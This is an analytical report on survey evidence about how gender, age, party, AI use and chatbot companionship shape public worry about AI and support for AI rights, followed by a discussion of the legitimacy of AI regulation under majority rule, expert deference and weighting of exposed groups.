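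The two groups did not differ in political orientation, so politics probably does not explain the gap in their views on AI rights. Replika users were about eight years older on average and had less education and lower incomes. The researchers also reported an analysis that adjusted for demographic traits. Many participants came from Facebook, Reddit and Discord groups for fans of each chatbot, which probably attract the most attached users.

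Manoli and colleagues interviewed 30 of the users and found that some felt deeply attached to their chatbots but denied that the chatbots deserved rights or had human qualities such as sentience.

Someone who confides in a chatbot every night may come to care how people treat it, then extend that concern to other AI systems. Manoli and colleagues suggest such a "spillover" because users who supported rights for their own chatbot also tended to support rights for AI in general (correlations of 0.78 among ChatGPT users and 0.72 among Replika users). But the two sets of questions were nearly identical. One statement was that no one should be able to turn off or kill the user's own chatbot, and another applied the same claim to AIs in general. People who agree with the first will usually agree with the second, whether or not using a chatbot has changed their views.

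People's views could also lead them to use companions. Replika users were more inclined than ChatGPT users to believe that artificial beings contain a spirit and to see minds in machines. Someone who already thinks this way has more reason to download a companion than someone who fears AI. The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show whether the views or the use came first. Each could also influence the other, with sympathetic people choosing companions and then growing more sympathetic.

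Only an experiment could separate the two. Researchers would ask people about AI rights and AI dangers, assign a random half of them to use a companion for several weeks, and then repeat the questions. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) shows that people will take part in such a trial. People who seek out a companion because they are lonely might respond differently from those assigned to use one.

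## Which explanations fit the divides

The other divides raise the same cause-and-effect problem as the one over AI companions, but researchers can check whether an explanation for one divide also fits the others. The table compares five kinds of explanation with the findings so far.

| Explanation | Prediction | A finding that fits | A finding that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk orientation and exposure | Cautious people, and people with more to lose, worry more | Women support workplace AI less than men do when job gains are uncertain | Concern among adults under 30 rose 16 points in two years |
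| Familiarity | People who use AI worry less | Young daily users are less anxious and angry about AI than young people who never use it | Adults under 30 use AI heavily and expect the most harm |
| Values and group identity | Gaps are widest on harms that touch a group's values | Democrats and Republicans differ most on the environment and not at all on medical research | Republicans worried more than Democrats in 2023 |
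| Trust and party cues | Gaps shift when power changes hands | Democrats lost confidence in the government's regulation of AI after Trump returned to office | Most of the rise in Democrats' concern came before 2024, under a Democratic president |
| Wording and sampling | Gaps shrink when the question or sample changes | The party gap ranges from 2 to 24 points | Women are more negative than men in both probability and opt-in samples |

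### Caution and personal exposure

Borwein and colleagues attribute the gender gap to risk orientation and risk exposure. In their US–Canada experiment, the gap closed when the scenario guaranteed job gains. If risk orientation is a general trait, people who worry more about AI should also worry more about unrelated hazards.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, compared worries about AI with worries about road safety, using August 2024 survey answers from 5,255 members of Pew Research Center's probability panel. They applied latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, to nine questions about AI. Six asked about particular harms: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job loss. The other three covered excitement, trust and regulation.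 The odds ratios in the table are relative to the largest group, the Concerned Pragmatists.

| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer on the six harms | Odds ratio, men to women | Odds ratio, ages 65+ to 30–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29% | Extremely concerned | 0.90 (could be chance) | 0.70 |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 43% | Very concerned | – | – |
| Moderate Skeptics | 18% | Somewhat concerned | 1.19 | 0.86 (could be chance) |
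| AI Ambivalent | 11% | Mixed, often low | 1.96 | 0.49 |

In this survey, men's odds of being in the least worried group were about twice women's, but their odds of being in the most alarmed group were nearly the same. This gender gap therefore comes mainly from men who worry little. People 65 and older were less likely to be at either extreme, which comparing averages would hide.

The Extreme Alarm group also rated all six local driving hazards in the survey, including speeding and drunk driving, as more serious than the other groups did, though some of the differences were tiny. That fits either a general tendency to worry or a habit of choosing the strongest answer, whatever the topic. Latent class analysis assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated within each group. This assumption failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions, which would happen if many people had such habits.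 The Moderate Skeptics, rather than the Extreme Alarm group, were the most doubtful about AI drivers.

Three of the four groups that Rafe and colleagues describe as qualitatively distinct differ mainly in how strongly they worry about the same six things. The analysis is therefore better evidence that people differ in how worried they are overall than that they hold four separate kinds of attitude.

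Even if that difference is real, a lasting temperament can't explain rapid changes like the shift in young adults' attitudes between 2024 and 2026 or the reversal of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Risk orientation is a more plausible explanation for the gender gap, which has lasted through several years of surveys.

Risk exposure can change quickly, so it might explain young adults' turn against AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June–July 2026 survey, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on employment, compared with 57% of those aged 30 to 49. But when Annenberg asked in February and March about people's own work, 44% of those aged 30 to 49 were worried about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 29% of adults under 30.

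More of the younger group had no job to lose, but excluding people who were not working only changes the figures to about 48% and 33%. Young adults therefore expect more harm to jobs in general but feel safer in their own. They may be thinking of jobs they hope to get later, which Annenberg's question about job loss would not have covered.

### Use and familiarity

According to the familiarity explanation, people fear AI because it is unfamiliar, and they become less afraid as they use it. If so, the groups that use AI least should worry most.

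Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, compared chatbot use with several other predictors of concern. In December 2025 they surveyed 2,002 UK adults on Prolific, 70% of whom agreed that they felt worried about the potential risks of AI chatbots. The question did not name a particular harm. In a regression that held the other traits equal, people who used chatbots at least weekly had 65% lower odds of being worried than everyone else, and men had 29% lower odds than women. The odds fell by 12% with each additional decade of age and by 8% with each ten points further right on a 100-point political scale. Having a degree made no significant difference.

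These ratios are easier to compare as percentages. If, for example, 60% of women who use chatbots less than weekly or never are worried, their odds of being worried are 60 to 40, or 1.5. For men who are alike in other respects, the odds are 1.5 × 0.71 = 1.07, or 52% (1.07 / 2.07). For women who use chatbots weekly, the odds are 1.5 × 0.35 = 0.53, or 34%.

The starting share of 60% is only an illustration, and it is too low for this sample. About two-thirds of respondents were weekly users. If 70% of the whole sample was worried and the odds ratio for weekly use was 0.35, then roughly 83% of less frequent users and 63% of weekly users were worried, leaving aside the other traits. The table gives the results for both starting shares.

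| Change in one trait | Odds ratio | Worried, starting from 60% | Worried, starting from 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots at least weekly | 0.35 | 34% | 63% |
| Man instead of woman | 0.71 | 52% | 78% |
| 40 years older | 0.60 | 47% | 75% |
| 50 points further right | 0.66 | 50% | 76% |

Enock and Margetts call gender the strongest and most consistent predictor of attitudes after use. For worry, whether gender matters more than age depends on the size of the age gap. The odds ratio is 0.71 for gender and 0.88 for each decade of age, which compounds to 0.60 over 40 years. If the model is right that age has a steady effect, a 70-year-old and a 30-year-old differ more in worry than a man and a woman do.

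The familiarity explanation fails for age. Older people in the British survey were less worried than younger people who used chatbots about as often. The gender gap also remained with use held equal, but the regression measured use only by whether people used chatbots weekly. Men are more likely to be daily users, at least in the US, so the gender estimate may still include some of the effect of use.

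Annenberg's survey, which uses a probability sample, shows the same pattern in the United States. In June and July 2026, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users, who had used it "many times" or almost every day. The gap between non-users and heavy users was 25 points, while the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 5. Adults under 30 were 17 points more likely than people 65 and older to expect a negative impact (47% to 30%).

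Differences in AI use don't explain why young adults are more pessimistic about AI than older adults. Only 15% of adults under 30 had not used AI in the past month, compared with 34% of those 65 and older. If non-users, light users and heavy users of every age held the average view for their level of use, about 38% of the youngest adults and 42% of the oldest would expect harm. The actual figures are 47% and 30%, so something other than use must be making young adults more pessimistic and older adults less so.

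Use also goes with less worry about some harms than others.

| Expect a negative impact over 10 years, June–July 2026 | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US as a whole | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

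Heavy users were more optimistic than non-users about the country, mainly because they saw more benefits. In February and March, 72% of heavy users expected AI to help medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. But heavy users were as pessimistic as non-users about jobs and privacy. Someone can find a chatbot useful every day without learning anything from it about layoffs or what a company does with the conversation.

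Neither survey shows whether use reduces worry or worry discourages use. Annenberg's two waves, four months apart, offer a weak test because the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between them. If using AI kept people optimistic, pessimism should have grown, but the share expecting a negative impact went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. Other events in those months could have hidden an effect.

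### Values and group identity

Another group of theories explains attitudes by who people are rather than what they know. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports a telephone survey from late 1992 and early 1993 in which a random sample of 1,512 Americans rated the health risks of 25 hazards, such as nuclear waste, pesticides and suntanning. White men gave lower ratings than white women, nonwhite men and nonwhite women, a pattern researchers later named the white male effect.

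Nonwhite men and women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress. If women were more cautious by nature, nonwhite women should also have rated the risks higher than nonwhite men did. Flynn and colleagues concluded that biology mattered less than power and trust, and suggested that white men may see less risk because they control and benefit from more of the activities that create it. The survey had just over 200 nonwhite respondents, though, so it could have missed a moderate gender gap among them.

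Flynn and colleagues then looked for the white men who accounted for the gap by setting aside those with the lowest ratings until the rest matched everyone else's average. They set aside 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%, although *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, a 2000 follow-up, puts the share at 30%. The procedure was bound to find such a group, because removing the lowest scorers from any below-average group will eventually raise its average to match.

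The attitudes of the 246 white men who saw little risk are more informative. These men were more conservative than the other respondents and more often had degrees, and 48% of them trusted government and industry to manage technological risks, compared with 31% of the others. But the comparison group also included 124 women and nonwhite men with similarly low ratings, so the figures can't show whether these attitudes are typical only of white men who see little risk or of anyone who does.

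Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005), in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, proposed that the effect comes from status. They place people on two scales, from hierarchy to equality and from individualism to solidarity. On their theory, people doubt that an activity is dangerous when their own group's standing depends on that activity, and readily believe it is dangerous when it gives standing to a rival group. A man who takes pride in his guns, for example, has a reason to think guns are safe. The published version, *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), calls this process identity-protective cognition. In a telephone survey of about 1,800 Americans on environmental, gun and abortion risks, sex and race affected risk perception only in combination with particular worldviews.

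The theory predicts that individualists and people who favor hierarchy will worry less about AI, because warnings about AI threaten business and its leaders. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 US adults and found that individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and skepticism about technology were important drivers of attitudes toward AI. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of reactions to ChatGPT, cites this survey as evidence that individualists view AI more positively, as the theory predicts.

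There is less support for a white male effect in attitudes toward AI. In the survey that Rafe and colleagues analyzed, Black respondents had higher odds than white respondents of being in the most alarmed group (odds ratio 1.40), which is consistent with the effect. Contrary to it, Hispanic respondents had higher odds than white respondents of being in the least worried group (1.64). The analysis treated gender and race as separate traits, so it does not show whether the gender gap is confined to white people. Pollsters could check this by reporting answers for women and men within each racial group, if their samples are large enough.

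The party gap tends to be widest on harms Democrats have long cared about. Annenberg's June–July survey shows whether the age gap follows the same pattern.

| Expect a negative impact | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ | Age gap | Party gap (Democrats minus Republicans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 67% | 35% | 32 | 21 |
| Education and skills | 51% | 29% | 22 | 13 |
| Accuracy of news and information | 63% | 43% | 20 | 12 |
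| Jobs | 69% | 50% | 19 | 16 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 | 9 |
| Privacy and data security | 72% | 64% | 8 | 9 |

The age and party gaps are both widest on the environment and narrowest on children's safety and privacy. The environmental age gap is partly a difference in certainty, since 23% of the oldest adults were unsure, compared with 5% of the youngest. Among people with an opinion, the age gap is about 25 points. Even if every young adult were a Democrat and every older adult a Republican, party would produce a gap of only 21 points, or about 23 among people with an opinion. Young adults therefore seem to worry about many of the same harms as Democrats for reasons beyond party.

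The party reversal is the hardest case for this approach. A fixed conservative aversion to AI can't explain it. Kahan's theory can, because what AI stands for may have changed, from a strange new machine that threatened traditional ways of life to big business and the Trump administration. But this explanation comes only in hindsight, and the theory could have explained the opposite result too, so the reversal gives it little support. To test the theory, researchers would have to record what AI stands for in each group, predict which group's worry will grow, and then see whether it does.

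Researchers have criticized the worldview scales. *Construct Validity of Cultural Theory Survey Measures* (Swedlow, Ripberger and colleagues, 2020) found that the questions predict attitudes reasonably well but generally fall short on face and content validity, meaning that they don't clearly measure what the theory describes. *Cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures* (Johnson, Swedlow and Mayorga, 2020) tested how well two versions of the scales predicted people's judgments of risk, and called their overall predictive power modest. The scales predicted somewhat better among people who knew more about politics, perhaps because they are quicker to connect an issue with a political side.

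### Trust and party cues

If people take their views of AI from leaders they trust, worry about AI comes partly from distrust of whoever is in charge. The white men who rated risks as low in Flynn and colleagues' study fit this idea, since they trusted government, industry and engineers more than other respondents did.

The theory most clearly explains confidence in the US government's regulation of AI, which moved in opposite directions among Democrats and Republicans when the presidency changed hands. It also helps explain why, in Annenberg's June–July survey, the parties were 5 points apart on AI's overall impact on the country but 22 points apart on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI (80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said it had). Party seems to affect people's judgment of the government more than their expectations of AI.

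Politicians may be divided in the same way. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of AI policymaking in US states, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 legislators and conducted case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four triggers that can turn a bipartisan issue into a partisan one: competing definitions of the problem, disagreement over policy tools, which interested groups take part, and which area of policy the issue ends up in. None requires the parties to disagree about how dangerous AI is. A Democrat and a Republican could fear the same harm but disagree over whether to address it through lawsuits or voluntary standards.

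It is less clear whose cues voters follow. Toscano and Stone tested quotations about AI on American voters. Pope Leo's call for AI's builders to cultivate moral discernment drew the most agreement, at 60%. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, came second, with 44% agreeing that AI works against the working man. Voters agreed least with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI. But each speaker made a different claim, so the ranking may reflect the claims more than the speakers. The Pope's claim, for example, is easy to agree with whoever makes it. A better test would attribute the same quotation to different speakers.

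In the British survey, left-leaning people worried more about chatbots than right-leaning people did, as in the United States. Britain had a Labour government at the time, so left-leaning people were not reacting to political opponents in power at home. They may have associated AI with Trump or with American technology companies, or their values may have made them more worried whoever governed.

Party cues also can't explain the largest divides in Annenberg's data, where views of AI's overall impact differ more by age and AI use than by party. A Republican president's enthusiasm for AI gives Democrats a reason to distrust it, but gives women no obvious reason to differ from men of the same party.

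### Wording and samples

Some gaps may come from how groups read a question, or from who joins a panel, rather than from differences in opinion.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* gives some evidence that Democrats and Republicans understand questions about AI's harms in much the same way, which makes it reasonable to compare their answers. When Rafe and colleagues sorted the two parties separately, they found the same four patterns of answers in both. The average similarity score was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.85 was the minimum they would accept. The lowest score was only 0.79, so at least one pattern differed somewhat between the parties.

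Annenberg's panel partly tests whether people give considered answers. It interviewed 1,241 people in both waves, about four months apart. The correlation between people's two answers on AI's expected impact was 0.64, which means that most people who were pessimistic in the spring remained so in the summer. Random clicking would produce a correlation near zero. But people who always choose the most negative answer would also look consistent, so the correlation doesn't prove that the answers were considered.

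The link between use and worry holds across different types of sample. Enock and Margetts acknowledge that their Prolific respondents were probably more at home with technology than most Britons. In their survey, 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC. But users are also more positive in Annenberg's probability sample, and in both surveys the gap between users and non-users is too large to be chance.

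The gender and age gaps in expected harm also appear in probability samples. Most findings on religion and AI companions come from opt-in panels, so they are more vulnerable to careless answers.

### The same divides in other countries

If an American president's support for AI created a divide, that divide should be weaker abroad, while one that comes from temperament or working life should appear in many countries. In Britain, as in recent American results, women, younger people and people on the left worried more. The odds of a British woman being worried were about 1.4 times a man's (1 divided by 0.71), with age, education, politics and AI use held equal.

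Biały and colleagues include earlier studies from the UK, Australia and Serbia in which younger people were more accepting of AI than older people. In the British regression, younger people were warier. Both results could be true, because people can accept AI and also worry about it, and the regression compares people who use chatbots about equally often. Still, the results suggest that the turn against AI among young adults may not be limited to the US.

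*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) examines one fear in more detail, that AI will become uncontrollable. It analyzes a June 2023 German government survey of 1,506 randomly chosen people, interviewed by telephone. About 70% agreed at least somewhat that they had this fear. The paper builds a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect questions and the answer to one changes the probable answers to the next. It then estimates how much of the variation in this fear each of the other answers could account for. The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.

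| Answer or trait | Share of variation in fear of uncontrollable AI |
|---|---|
| Whether AI will make everyday life easier | 41.0% |
| Whether AI will spread more misinformation | 38.2% |
| Whether EU regulation of AI is strict enough | 28.6% |
| Age | 2.3% |
| Education | 0.6% |
| Sex | 0.2% |
| Voting intention | 0.0% |

Among people who strongly disagreed that AI would make life easier, 64% strongly feared losing control of AI, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed. Demographic traits added almost no explanatory power. Voting intention mattered more for policy, accounting for 13% of the variation in support for legal requirements, though 94% of left-leaning and 88% of right-leaning voters were in favor.

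Beliefs about AI will nearly always predict other beliefs about AI better than age or sex does, because people who like AI tend to answer every question about it favorably. Cremaschi and colleagues' diagram also can't show that believing AI is useful reduces the fear of losing control, since the fear could just as easily make AI seem less useful. They sensibly allowed demographic traits to influence beliefs but not the reverse. However, the data alone don't show which beliefs influence which others.

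The survey is from 2023, before the US parties switched positions, so the lack of a political divide in Germany may be out of date. It is still a useful contrast with Enock and Margetts' results because it shows that politics can be linked to general worry about chatbots but not to a particular fear such as loss of control.

### What group traits leave unexplained

None of these explanations accounts for most of the differences between individuals. The British regression of worry had a pseudo-R² of 0.05, where 0 means the traits don't help predict a person's answer and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Rafe and colleagues' model had a pseudo-R² of 0.025, even though it included age, gender, race, education, income, party and ideology.

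A demographic gap can be real and still explain little of the variation in people's views. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, women were 12 points more likely than men to be very concerned about AI. But if women and men each make up half the population, gender accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in who is very concerned.

Worry about AI and concern for its welfare also aren't opposite ends of a single scale. On some questions in Dreksler and colleagues' 2024 survey, women and religious people were more opposed to AI systems with subjective experience, but the researchers reported no difference in support for AI rights by gender or religion. Liberals were already more willing than conservatives to protect such systems when the two groups were about equally worried about human extinction.

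Frequency of use comes closest to predicting both attitudes, since frequent users worry less and are more willing to protect AI systems. Familiarity could explain why younger respondents in the 2024 survey were more willing than older ones to grant AI systems computing rights and autonomy, but it can't explain why they have since become more pessimistic about AI than their elders.

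## What the divides mean for the legitimacy of AI rules

Governments have to write AI rules for people on both sides of these divides. A rule is legitimate if people have reason to accept it even when they disagree with it, as voters accept the election of a candidate they opposed. Surveys can measure whether people like a rule or say they would follow it, but not whether they have good reason to follow it, which is a question for political philosophy.

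A rule can be legitimate even when demographic groups disagree about it, because elections and legislatures exist to settle disagreements. Its legitimacy is more likely to suffer when few of the people who write the rules come from a worried group, or when one group comes to see the rules as its opponents' work.

### Kinds of legitimacy

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say in a decision, for example by voting. Output legitimacy comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt, a scholar of European politics, later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how the decision is made, such as whether officials work openly, give reasons and treat competing interests fairly.

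An AI rule can meet one test of legitimacy and fail another. If engineers at a few AI companies wrote a safety standard in private and it prevented serious accidents, the public would benefit but would have had no say. Similarly, a voter could welcome Trump's executive order on state AI laws but dislike that it bypassed Congress.

Output legitimacy depends on people seeing what a rule does and being able to change it. That works reasonably well for AI in schools or hiring, where voters can judge the results after a few years. It can't work for human extinction, since nobody would be left to judge, so acceptance of a rule meant to prevent extinction has to come mostly from how the rule is made.

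Another standard is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin has argued that, taken literally, it would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. American rules for AI developers, for example, affect people in Indonesia, who can't vote in American elections, and people who are not yet born. If it is possible to wrong an AI system, the principle might cover AI systems too.

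### What most people agree on

Quinnipiac University polled Americans again in September 2026, after warnings about rogue AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In the poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 91% said it was important for the US to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

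Only 9% opposed the standards, so even without a breakdown by group, it is clear that no large demographic group was mostly opposed. In a group that makes up a quarter of adults, at most 36% could be opposed, and only if every opponent in the country belonged to it.

Quinnipiac also asked what US companies should do about the pace of development. Of those polled, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar result from a poll the same month, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

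The Annenberg Public Policy Center published group figures for a related question, on how far the government has gone in regulating AI.

| US adults, June–July 2026 | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68% | 8% |
| Democrats | 80% | 8% |
| Independents | 61% | 10% |
| Republicans | 58% | 9% |
| Ages 18–29 | 74% | 9% |
| Ages 30–49 | 64% | 12% |
| Ages 50–64 | 67% | 5% |
| Ages 65+ | 70% | 6% |
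| Did not use AI in the past month | 71% | 13% |
| Light users | 70% | 8% |
| Heavy users | 63% | 6% |

A majority of every group answers "too little," and even the 58% among Republicans is above half by more than the margin of error. The 22-point party gap is between a large majority and a smaller one.

Annenberg did not break these answers down by gender, but Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives some indication. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published this survey of 2,000 US adults. It lists 17% of respondents as content for companies to develop, under current conditions, AI that matches skilled human experts, although its summary puts the figure at just under one in ten. Men made up 64% of that group. If 17% is right, about 22% of men and 12% of women were content, so men were nearly twice as likely to hold this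 view, though most did not.

This agreement comes partly from vague questions. "Guardrails" could mean rules for the companies that build AI or for the people who use it. When Quinnipiac University asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Some respondents also support incompatible policies. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

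Agreement weakens when questions become more specific. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans gave priority to protecting the public interest. But 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the US to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. When Annenberg asked in February and March whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure.

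*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the same pattern in the September NORC poll. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on limiting environmental harm. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle AI better, so the near tie between the parties on AI does not come from strong loyalty on both sides.

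The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute advocates for such policies. Voters who favor an off switch have also not said who should control it, and the parties divide on that kind of question.

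### Regulatory preferences in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people recruited from opt-in panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation." The overall average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, with the US at 5.40.

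In a regression, agreement rose with age, education and income. People 65 and older scored 0.60 points higher than those aged 18 to 34, and people with high education scored 0.66 points higher than those with low education. Gender, occupation and left–right ideology made no significant difference.

The regression does not show that women and men want the same AI rules. It models only how strongly people agree that AI needs regulation, and someone who wants a light code of practice can agree as strongly as someone who wants a ban. It also controls for perceived risk. People who saw more risk supported regulation more, so if women see more risk than men, this control removes part of any gender gap. The analysis was exploratory, as Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned it in advance.

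The main experiment tested what kind of regulation people want. Each respondent compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals, which varied at random in their purpose (strengthening people's safety or technological innovation), who would write them (governments or technology firms) and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

Proposals aimed at safety won roughly 56% of comparisons and proposals aimed at innovation won roughly 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This doesn't mean that 56% of people prefer safety. Government authorship and international scope mattered much less, at about 3 points each. Left-leaning and right-leaning respondents had similar preferences.

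Americans favored safety over innovation and government over firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Only 61% of all respondents, and 57% of the Americans, passed a demanding attention check. The preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably don't explain them.

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to trust and comply with rules that match their preferences. They classify current US policy as combining innovation, self-regulation by companies and national scope, which was the least popular of the eight possible combinations. They conclude that this policy risks public resistance.

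That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, which did not measure whether people would resist. Even the less popular features received average support ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so many people would apparently accept a rule they would not have chosen. Legitimacy is closer to accepting a rule despite disagreeing with it than to preferring that rule. The US classification is also debatable because some states have their own AI laws.

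### Following the majority

The simplest answer to who should decide is that governments should do what most people want. This treats each person's view equally, whatever their sex, age or job, and governments wouldn't have to judge which group's fears are reasonable. It would also be easy to apply to independent safety standards, which hardly anyone opposes.

Large majorities can have little influence if few people care enough to base their vote on the issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted from May 29 to June 3, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

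A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and did put AI there, so roughly two-thirds of the people who ranked AI highly must have had some other harm in mind, or perhaps a benefit. A politician who ignores fear of extinction would therefore lose few votes over it, while an AI company that expects a rule to cost it money has a strong reason to lobby.

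The phrase "and don't care" in the poll's title is probably unfair. A voter can believe that AI may end humanity and still name the cost of living because no candidate offers a credible way to reduce the AI risk. People may also say that extinction is "likely" without having thought about it much. The poll can't distinguish these explanations, which matters when deciding whether to follow the majority. Voters who see no good option could start voting on AI if a party offered one, while those who haven't thought about it much might change their minds when they hear a rule's drawbacks.

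Some evidence suggests that opinions on regulation are stable despite the issue's low salience. In Annenberg's surveys, 65% of adults said in February and March that the government had done too little, and 68% said so in June and July, a difference that could be due to chance. Four months is a short period for testing stability, though.

Rules passed in a crisis, such as an AI disaster, would probably have public support, but legislators would have less time to hear from the groups who disagree. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compares AI to abortion, where polls did not show how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. A colleague worries that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters.

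Whether a majority supports a rule also depends on how the question is worded. Support for a ban on AI systems with feelings ranges from 31% to 66% depending on the survey, so a government that promised to follow the majority on that issue would have to decide which survey to use. Following the majority works best where results are consistent across polls, as they are for mandatory safety standards.

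### Deferring to experts

Governments already let specialists make many technical decisions, such as which drugs are safe enough to sell. Most people don't have time to learn how AI systems fail, and they may fear whichever harm is in the news. Experts can also protect minorities from a frightened majority.

AI experts are much more optimistic about the technology than the public. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The gap was larger on how people do their jobs, where 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected a positive effect.

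The experts Pew surveyed also differed from the public in gender balance. Among them, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of women and men, the overall figure would have been about 50%, so gender balance alone would remove only about 6 points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public. Female experts were still more optimistic than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect on society in February 2026.

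Balanced panels would therefore not make experts think like the public, but they would change what the panels say. Only 15% of the AI researchers Dreksler and colleagues surveyed were not men. A committee drawn at random from such a field would usually have a comfortable majority of optimists, who would outvote, before the public heard the argument, the members who doubt that AI will do much good.

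The reply to the case for experts is that knowing how AI works is different from knowing what it will do to society. An engineer can judge whether a safety test is reliable, but is no better placed than an economist, or arguably a union official, to predict what will happen to clerical workers. Experts' optimism exceeds the public's by the most on jobs, where technical knowledge helps least. Experts' careers also depend on AI succeeding.

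Education and income may widen the distance between the people who write AI rules and the public. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who combined high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government over company authority was 8.6 points stronger. If rule-makers resemble this elite, they will tend to put less weight on safety than the public does.

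People still accept a role for experts. In Bryson Gillette's survey, the most popular choices for deciding how to develop advanced AI were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations, with technology companies fourth. Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People seem to want independent experts, and the 86% who support independent standards are asking for a kind of delegation. Voters could decide how much risk to accept and let specialists work out which tests a system must pass.

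Even that division depends on trusting whoever appoints the specialists. Republicans and Democrats swapped places in their confidence in US regulation of AI after the presidency changed hands, so each party's confidence in a regulator that one president can replace would probably shift in the same way.

### Giving more weight to the people most exposed

AI rules won't affect everyone equally, and a simple majority can seriously harm a small group. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. The all-affected principle suggests that he should have more influence over rules for those trucks than someone who will only notice cheaper deliveries. Labor laws that require employers to negotiate with unions already work partly this way.

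It is hard to decide who is most exposed. Borwein and colleagues had to use education as a proxy for exposure, and workers' own fears are an imperfect guide. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 49% of voters earning $50,000 or more expected AI to widen the income gap, compared with 37% of those earning less, who would presumably have more to lose if it did.

People who feel exposed also don't necessarily want more regulation. Annenberg's February–March survey asked about both.

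| US adults, February–March 2026 | Worried about losing job or hours to AI | Government has done too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 70% |
| 30–49 | 44% | 57% |
| 50–64 | 28% | 65% |
| 65+ | 8% | 73% |

Adults aged 30 to 49 were the most worried about their own work and the least likely to want more regulation. Those 65 and older, most of whom had retired, were the least worried about their own work and the most likely to want more regulation. By June and July the age differences on regulation had narrowed enough that they could be due to chance. Still, these figures give no reason to expect that giving the most worried workers extra votes would lead to stricter rules. Some may want retraining or unemployment pay more than limits on AI, or may use AI at work and fear rules that would take it away.

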